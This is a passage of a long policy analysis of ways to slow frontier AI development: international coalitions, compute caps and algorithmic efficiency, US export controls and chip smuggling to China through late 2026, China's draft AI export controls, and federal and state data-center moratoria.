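Some parts of the chip supply chain would be easier to restrict than others. If the United States stayed out, Micron could go on making memory and Intel could go on making some advanced chips, but only ASML sells new lithography machines of this kind. If ASML refused to sell them, the effect would still take time, because factories could keep using the machines they have.

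A coalition has much less power over what outsiders already possess. It cannot recall chips it has sold or lost to smugglers, and Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. It also cannot stop outsiders from improving algorithms. MIRI worries particularly about researchers who move abroad, because so few people can advance the frontier that even a handful would matter. Its draft agreement would make it illegal for citizens of member countries to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere.

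This leverage would let the United States and its allies exclude almost every country except China, the competitor they worry about most. China has many chips, strong researchers and a national effort to reproduce each step of the supply chain, although MIRI describes its progress as slow. MIRI thinks that if China joined the coalition, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art chips.

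### Proposals for coalitions

O'Keefe's plan is modeled on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. The United States and its democratic allies would found the group, and most other states could join if they accepted three obligations. Each member would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards. Members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cash or subsidized access to models. All members would cooperate to keep dangerous models and the chips needed to build them from nonmembers.

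An international body would write the standards, and members would put them into their own laws. The body's inspectors would check compliance, and members would also review one another. A country that broke the rules could face expulsion and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe acknowledges several unsolved problems: governments may go easy on their own national champions or on military projects, and a country could accept shared chips and model weights, then leave with them. He also leaves open whether China could join.

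*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could not import advanced chips unless an international AI agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. The United States and its allies could also carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project, which would reduce competition among them.

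The United States has already tried to restrict chip sales according to how much it trusts each country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American rule due to take effect in May 2025 divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that could buy nothing, and a large middle group. The Trump administration dropped the rule that month. A group of allies that relies on American chip policy would need an arrangement that lasts through changes of president.

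Other proposals from 2025 start with middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race and may suffer whatever the winner does. One proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. India and the European Union, where ASML is based, would together roughly meet this threshold. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and imports of AI services. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research cross a red line and how to punish each one, from tighter export controls to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat dangerous research as grounds for military self-defense. As membership grew, the disadvantages of staying out would grow too, until even a superpower preferred to join.

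The coalition is most vulnerable before then, because Washington or Beijing could threaten its members one at a time, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense. Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for members that give in, but a government will accept such penalties only if it already believes that superintelligence threatens its survival. Forethought has published nearly the opposite advice, that middle powers should help the United States beat China and use its need for them to secure a share of the gains.

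### A cap on training runs and how it erodes

Allies that don't want to stop training altogether could agree to limit the size of training runs, usually measured by the total number of computing operations. Companies could then go on improving smaller models, and no member country could attract business by allowing larger runs. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for three months. Governments can find and inspect an installation of that size.

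But companies keep learning to do more with the same compute. If they need *g* times less compute each year to reach a given capability, then after *t* years a fixed cap of *C* operations admits a model that would originally have needed

C × g^t.

With *g* equal to 3, a common estimate, this reaches ten times the original limit after about 2.1 years.

Estimates of *g* differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates, three between 2.5 and 3.2 and one of 1.1, to get about 2.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute and finds a median of about ten, but calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest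 estimate.

The table shows what some of these rates would mean. The last column applies the earlier formula for delay to a cap fixed at the size of today's largest run. It assumes that only efficiency would improve under the cap, and that training compute would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year, as the safety report says it has.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time until a fixed cap admits the equivalent of ten times the original limit | Where a falling cap must stand after two years (start = 100) | Delay from a fixed cap for a capability 12 months away |
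|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 25 | 28 months |
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 16 | 21 months |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 11 | 18 months |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 | 11 months |
| 10 | 1 year | 1 | 8 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 0.03 | 5 months |

These delays are possible only if every developer near the frontier complies. If China did not join an allied cap, its progress would limit the delay, much as it limits the delay from an American pause.

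The cap itself would probably change *g*. MIRI's figure of 60 is for developers reproducing what another model could already do, sometimes by training on that model's outputs. Under a cap, they would have no larger new model to learn from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to expect slower erosion. It attributes most of the measured gains to a few methods that help large runs far more than small ones. In very small runs (about 10^16 operations), efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold at the frontier. Some of the historical gain therefore came from making runs bigger, which a cap forbids. But a company that can't train larger models has more reason to look for efficient ones, and automated AI research could speed up the search.

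Dividing the cap by *g* every year would offset the erosion. If the cap falls as fast as efficiency improves, larger or better-designed runs no longer produce more capable models. Carlsmith suggests tightening compute limits over time because of this erosion, and MIRI's draft agreement lets a technical body lower its thresholds immediately when waiting would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days unless the member governments' council objects.

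A lower cap, however, means a government has to watch more people. Suppose the cap starts at 10^26 operations. If *g* is 3, after two years it takes 3,600 H100s to reach the cap in three months, which is still a large installation. If *g* is 60, nine H100s are enough. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let anyone keep 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in an unmonitored building. Cheaper hardware also makes secret training easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. Combined with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, this would cut the cost of an illegal run to a tenth in about 20 months.

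A developer can also get around a cap without breaking it, for instance by running a finished model for longer on each problem. Violations are harder to detect if a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict research on algorithms to hold back AI for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

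### Restraint by one actor and by many

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for a company or country to slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. Burning a lead gives it only as much time as it is ahead. If it drops out, it can still publish safety research, but the others keep creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

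Restraint by several actors can last longer. Carlsmith thinks it is more likely to work within one country, where a government can bind all the companies at once, though he is fairly pessimistic even there. Between countries, he worries most about secret work on algorithms. If efficiency doubles about every eight months, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Restraint would probably slow these efficiency gains by leaving less compute for experiments. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades.

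Restarting is also difficult. Carlsmith wants a system that decides, at each new level of capability, whether developers have done enough to continue. A national regulator can examine a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. But an international regulator would employ people from rival countries, and the United States might assume that anything it showed them would reach China.

He also questions whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A future in which your country wins can be given a value of 1, extinction 0, and a future in which the rival wins some value *v* in between. If surviving after both go slowly is worth the average of the two victories, slowing together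 is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Racing while the rival goes slowly is worth 0.5, so slowing together is better whenever *v* is more than about 0.11.

So a country should slow down if it expects its rival to, unless it considers the rival's victory almost as bad as extinction. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Trust matters much more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, and assuming that the other side will race can cause a race. But Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" seems to reflect that disbelief more than distrust of a rival.

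### Whether going first helps

MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, thinks a halt by the leading country alone would probably not be enough because the second country would catch up and carry on. PauseAI also concedes that national pauses might fail. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose described a possible failure in which developers in the pausing country secretly rent chips abroad, the researchers who care least about safety join foreign companies, and other governments seize the chance to attract investment. As those other countries catch up, pressure grows to end the pause all at once. Rules against helping foreign projects, like MIRI's, would address the first two problems but not the others.

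Lifland and colleagues reply that China might follow an American pause because it also wants AI to be safe, and that if China didn't follow at first, the experience would help with a later agreement. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that slowing American models might be enough to slow Chinese ones, since Chinese developers learn from them. Its evidence is a few social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate, and it acknowledges that this is speculation. It also notes that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American companies now use.

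No country has paused frontier training, so the evidence on whether others would follow has to come from other cases. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to the successful ban on CFCs, the chemicals that destroyed ozone. The United States had banned them in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the worldwide treaty. But CFCs had substitutes and gave nobody a military advantage. Nuclear testing, which has military value, is a closer but less encouraging comparison. The Soviet Union stopped its tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987.

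The Soviet Union could resume because it had given up little that it couldn't recover. Lifland and colleagues want an American pause to be reversible too, with the United States speeding up again if China came close to overtaking it. That would limit the loss if they are wrong about China. It would also give China a reason to reciprocate, since the American pause would last longer if China slowed down too.

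## Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

A country that slows its own AI companies can keep doing so only while its rivals stay behind. The United States tries to keep China behind with export controls, rules that bar companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad without a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and decides whether to grant licenses.

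### What the controls cover

The controls cover AI chips, the memory used with them, and the machines that make both. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, scores about 15,800. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts that at nine times the limit for chips sold to China without a license.

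High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. A factory cannot finish an AI chip without this memory, however many processors it has. The finest circuits require ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make circuits almost as fine by printing each layer several times, but the factory then makes fewer chips and a larger share are defective. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses this method.

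BIS also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Its rules therefore bar TSMC in Taiwan from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer.

### The rules from 2018 to December 2026

In 2018 Washington began urging the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from SMIC. Without that pressure, China would have received its first one in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In October 2022 the United States targeted AI directly by banning sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, and restricting more chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar controls on tools. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, and in October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover those too. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.

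In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for these sales with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the chip and that making it for China will not take factory capacity from them. The buyer must show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

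Few H200s reached China at first. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and Beijing was also holding up sales. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

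Until November 19, 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect that day, requires a license to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H200s. Data centers already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

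Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling its most advanced DUV machines to China or servicing those already there. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to align their own rules. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

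### How long a rule takes to matter

Export controls take roughly two years to start weakening models if they cover chips, and roughly five if they cover chipmaking equipment. A company needs perhaps six to twelve months to buy and install chips and another six to eighteen to develop a model with them, so a ban on new chips starts to take effect after one to two and a half years. Equipment restrictions reduce a factory's output only when it would otherwise have expanded or moved to finer circuits, perhaps three or four years after the restrictions begin. The missing chips then take another year or two to affect models.

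The history of EUV fits this rule fairly well. China would have received its first EUV machine in 2019, and by 2023 the lack of these machines was clearly limiting SMIC. If the effect on models takes another year or two, the total is five or six years. The limit still holds, as Huawei's published plan shows its new chips for 2026 having less processing power than its best chip of 2025.

The two-year figure for chips matches what Chinese developers said, but not how their models performed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In July 2025, almost three years after the ban, AI Frontiers found no significant gap between Chinese and American models on benchmarks. The ban was far from complete, since China legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips in 2024 alone.

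Controls on memory visibly affected chip production within about a year. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025, enough for about 750,000 of its best chips, which use two dies each. But it would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 of those chips because it lacked memory.

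| Item | Sales to China in December 2026 | Time before a new restriction would weaken Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips in other countries | License needed above about 760 H200s per data center | Months |
| AI chips | Case-by-case licenses for the H200, presumption of denial for stronger chips | 1 to 2.5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | License needed | 2 to 3 years |
| EUV machines | No sales | 5 to 6 years |
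| Advanced DUV machines | Some sales continue | About 5 years, or less if servicing stops |

These estimates are rough, and stockpiles can lengthen all of them. If a dangerous capability is only a year or two away, new equipment rules will not affect who reaches it first.

### How short of chips China is

By McGuire's median estimate, Huawei produced less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and the figure will fall to 1% in 2027. The better-known figures of 5% and 2% come from an aggressive scenario in which Huawei makes twice as many chips. The percentage falls because Nvidia's chips are improving faster and Nvidia makes far more of them. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expects it to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by then, it would produce less than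 half as much computing power as Nvidia.

McGuire favors the controls. His figures cover only Huawei's output, so they leave out other Chinese chip designers and don't measure what Chinese developers can use. A shell company secretly ordered nearly three million dies for Huawei from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Huawei probably used some of them in chips it finished in 2025, so its domestic production may be even weaker than it looks.

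Smuggling may add more to China's supply of compute than Huawei does. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. In McGuire's median scenario for 2025, Huawei makes 400,000 chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that each performs 60% as well as an Nvidia H100, so together they are worth about 240,000 H100s. By these figures, smugglers have supplied at least three times as much compute as Huawei made in a year.

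The public evidence for smuggling comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China lists where a server was made, while Taiwan lists where it goes first, so a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. Servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. However, the category includes ordinary servers, and some of the expensive ones could contain legally licensed H200s. SemiAnalysis also sells the more detailed data behind its 1.5-gigawatt estimate, so outsiders can't easily check it.

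Chinese companies also rented a lot of compute abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that cloud companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of business since the November rule. A cluster of 760 H200s would need about ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, so the rule should stop Chinese companies from renting a single site for frontier training. The rule does less to stop experiments, which a company can divide among many small data centers as long as their operators don't link them. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

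### What the shortage has done to Chinese models

AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had severely hurt Chinese chipmaking without seriously slowing improvements in Chinese models. The controls may have done more to limit how many people could use those models. DeepSeek had to restrict access after its R1 model became popular in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to serve everyone. But media reports at the time suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in badly run data centers. If so, poor management caused some of the shortage.

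Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how good Chinese models would be without them. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, without the controls. Western chipmakers might then have invested less because they expected lower profits. Chinese developers might also have used their compute less carefully, since scarcity pushed companies such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. Chinese developers can also make up for some missing chips by distilling American models. A small gap between American and Chinese models is therefore consistent with the controls having a large effect, a small effect, or an effect that is still to come.

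Some published estimates measure compute, while others measure capability. McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China computing power that it could not otherwise produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. That is a delay of two to three years in compute, but the delay in capability may be different. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads in capability by four to eight months, but American money, researchers and experience also contribute to that lead. Without controls, it might be shorter or might not exist.

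Greenblatt's formula roughly converts a loss of compute into a delay. Suppose a Chinese company without controls would be 12 months away from some capability. If the controls halve its research compute but don't affect its researchers, its progress slows by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.4, and it reaches the capability four months late. If they cut its research compute to a sixth, it is 15 months late.

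McGuire's scenario implies that a ban would cut China's supply of new chips roughly sixfold. The three million H200s would be equal to about five times Huawei's 2026 production by his median estimate, so adding them would multiply the new supply by six. The actual effect of a ban would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies also have older chips, smuggled chips and rented ones. Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter would amount to only about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each, less than 3% of the number in McGuire's scenario.

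### How a longer lead can become a delay

These delays apply only to China, and they postpone a capability's first appearance anywhere in the world only if the leading country also slows down. In the earlier example of the grid-attacking AI, suppose export controls push the Chinese date from October 2028 to July 2029. The American company still finishes in January 2028, so the first appearance isn't delayed, but the American lead grows from nine months to eighteen. If American companies use the extra nine months to slow down, the capability first appears nine months later.

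Amodei's plan depends on that second step, but no American export rule requires it. The controls take effect whether or not American companies slow down, and Trump values the lead as a way to win the race. Under current policy, stricter controls would most likely put China further behind without changing when the United States reaches each dangerous capability.

Export controls could even speed up frontier AI slightly. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026. If Nvidia sold that capacity to customers outside China instead, they would get about 10% more. If American AI companies' research compute rose by that much, Greenblatt's formula implies that they would progress about 4% faster and reach a capability 12 months away two weeks early. Nvidia might not be able to switch its production easily, and losing the Chinese market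 reduces the money it can invest. But the controls are more likely to speed up the frontier slightly than to slow it down.

Export controls are more useful when combined with a domestic pause. Lifland and colleagues expect China to need a year to catch up. If controls held Chinese progress to three quarters of its normal speed, catching up would take 16 months, and an American pause could last four months longer. Controls on rented compute and smuggling would be especially important during a pause, when American companies might have spare chips and good reasons to let others use them.

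### Self-sufficiency and trust

A common objection is that export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers. ASML says a blockade on its machines would speed up the development of Chinese ones, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reports in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has a financial interest in saying so, since China accounts for about 20% of its revenue this year, but the argument is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy ASML's machines has little reason to use worse domestic ones. If it couldn't, its orders for domestic machines would help pay to improve them.

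China was already trying to replace foreign equipment before 2018, though, without much success. Its best-known lithography company, SMEE, was founded in 2002 and still had almost no market share in 2025. McGuire reads Huawei's plans as evidence that the controls are working, because the company is falling further behind despite its strong incentive to catch up. The objection matters little if dangerous AI is two years away, but it is stronger if dangerous AI is ten years away, because by then China may have a complete supply chain of its own, and the United States and its allies would have lost their influence over its chip supply.

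Selling chips is supposed to avoid this problem by keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. When Beijing blocked imports of an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip, McGuire said this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. But Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington approved the much better H200, which suggests that it also wants to protect Chinese chipmakers. James reports that these chipmakers have taken over much of the Chinese market. American sales can't keep China dependent if its government won't allow them. However, a larger market share for Huawei doesn't give Chinese developers more compute in total.

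Another objection is that the controls harm the trust a worldwide agreement would need. Chinese officials and experts see them as an attempt to hold their country back. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), accused certain countries of restricting China's research and development. BIS's explanation of the November rule gives him some support, since it cites threats from Chinese military and intelligence use and doesn't offer to relax the controls in return for safety commitments.

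Supporters of controls reply that the United States needs something to offer in negotiations, and that China wants chips. In late 2025 Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and in exchange Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other industries need. The American suspension now runs to January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The deal shows that the two sides can trade restrictions, though neither gave up anything that would slow AI. Controls would probably help more if the United States said in advance which safety commitments would end them, as O'Keefe's plan does by promising chips to countries that accept common standards.

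### China's own proposed controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies to a national list, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit exports of 14 and require licenses for the other 26. The prohibited technologies include models trained on the state's most sensitive data, agents for defense and critical infrastructure, and AI that generates malicious code.

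荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains that a large model would need a license if its training used at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. Companies would need permission to transfer ownership of such a model abroad, license its technology to foreigners, or install an unpublished version on foreign premises. The controls follow a dispute over Manus, a Chinese AI agent whose developer moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April, Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

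Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. Technology that is already public is exempt. Of the three models with more than two trillion parameters, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are therefore exempt, but Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is covered because Baidu has kept it closed. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from the news site 上游新闻, reports that companies must already register covered exports while the draft is under discussion, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so without difficulty.

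The Chinese draft would not slow AI development in China, because it does not limit what a company may train at home. It could, however, create problems for Chinese companies that depend on foreign chips. SemiAnalysis expects the American rule on rented compute to push them towards training at home and running their models abroad, but the Chinese draft may require a license to put an unpublished frontier model on foreign servers. A company could avoid that requirement by publishing the model's weights, but this would make them available to everyone. The United States had its own rule on exporting the weights of closed models, as part of a 2025 framework, but the Trump administration never enforced the framework, and BIS formally removed the rule in November.

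## Electricity, permits and local opposition to data centers

Export controls leave American companies free to install as many chips as they can buy, but limits on data centers restrict where those companies can put them. Most Americans who oppose a data center object to higher power bills, water use or noise, and aren't trying to slow AI research. They could still slow it by blocking data centers, which every frontier company needs.

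### How a data center gets built

A developer looks for land near a strong power line or gas pipeline and asks the local government to zone it for a data center. State agencies decide on permits for air pollution and water use. Meanwhile, the developer applies to the utility for a grid connection. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as a mid-size city, so the utility may have to build new lines and substations first. Some developers put gas turbines on the site instead. Either way, they need large transformers to change the voltage. Manufacturers build these transformers and big turbines to order, and buyers often wait years for them.

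The developer then constructs the building and installs the chips. The table's times for power plants, construction and chips are Epoch AI's estimates from 2025. The other times are rougher because they vary a lot from place to place.

| Step | Typical time | What can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Months if nobody objects | A refusal by the council, a local ban, a referendum |
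| Environmental permits | Months to years | A state moratorium, lawsuits |
| Grid connection | Often several years for a very large site | Too little spare power, transformer shortages, a pause on approvals |
| On-site power plant | 2 to 3 years | Air permits, turbine shortages |
| Construction | 1 to 2 years, up to 3 for a very large site | A federal moratorium |
| Chips | About 6 months | Chip shortages |

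The steps overlap, and some companies take much more or less time than these figures. xAI finished its first Colossus site, which held more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, should take four to five years.

Opponents have the most power at the start, before the developer has spent much money. The developer of Project Jarvis, a one-gigawatt site planned for old farmland in Florida, offered to build its own water facilities and keep the buildings out of sight of the road. The local planning board still voted against the project in October 2025, and the developer withdrew the following February after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) describes it as the largest project canceled after opposition that quarter. Neighbors can do much less once a data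 center is running, so local opposition mostly affects compute that companies would have started using a few years later.

### Larger projects take longer anyway

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would slow as projects got larger, even without opposition. Investors don't know how much a far larger AI system would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They will probably pay for a tenfold one and see how well the resulting products sell before deciding on the next. Each round takes longer than the last. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but at larger scales it has to buy chips, then build data centers, then power plants, and eventually pay for new chip factories, which take four to five years.

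Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. At the 2025 rate of growth, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to about 2035, because the delays add up over successive expansions. Epoch accepts that the effect could be half as large, and that automation or political pressure could speed up construction. It also notes that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies used a larger share of their compute for training.

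Growth in AI computing power has slowed since 2023 but is still fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The slowdown fits Epoch's argument, although 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy chips after the success of ChatGPT. The largest data centers are also getting larger. In 2025 the largest that Epoch knew of was Colossus, at about 300 megawatts. By September 2026 it was xAI's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment alone.

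If Epoch is right about how investors behave, blocking one project can also delay the next. Investors who are waiting to see what a new data center earns will have to wait longer if permitting delays it by a year.

### The federal moratorium bill

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to stop data center construction nationwide. One stated purpose is to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

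The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill best known for its 20-megawatt threshold, applies to sites of any size that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. It also applies to sites above 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 to 13,000 advanced chips, if they can supply at least 20 kilowatts to one rack of servers or cool their hardware with liquid. Most new AI data centers do both.

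The bill would halt work on unfinished sites and bar companies from upgrading existing ones. Replacing old chips with better ones would probably count as an upgrade, since the bill treats server racks as part of a data center. The bill would therefore come close to freezing American compute at its current level, though companies could still train models on the chips they already have.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from losing their jobs to AI, and spread the wealth that AI companies create. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, received no subsidies, used union labor, and had the consent of the communities around them. One of these laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Only the approval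 requirement deals directly with the safety of models, and it would not prevent a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of computer hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors want to prevent a global race. Few countries, if any, have laws that meet all these conditions, so the ban would at first apply to nearly every country, including American allies. For the ban to work, the department would also have to control chips that TSMC ships directly from Taiwan to other countries, as it already does for Huawei.

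A less noticed part of the bill could help with other restraints. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on the energy use of every AI data center, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas to verify the reports. The reports would not have to include the number of chips, but a government that wanted to cap compute could use them to decide which data centers to investigate.

Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, judged the bill unlikely to advance and reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Trump's interior secretary that a moratorium would wave a "surrender flag" to China. Nine Democrats cosponsored the House version when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center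 Moratorium Act* (2026).

The November elections improved the bill's chances somewhat. Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reported that two weeks later, a group of current and newly elected House members called for the bill to pass. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also called for a moratorium and urged his party to act before it lost its majority.

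But the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Trump wants more data centers, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguishes politicians who want to hold developers accountable from those who would halt construction nationally. The first group is larger, and Trump has said he would have signed a bill that made technology companies pay for the power plants their data centers need. Such a law is much more likely than a moratorium while he is president.

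### State moratoria and the November votes

States have acted faster than Congress. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers, pausing their state environmental permits for up to a year while officials write new rules, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The order halts $10 billion of development, according to the title of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

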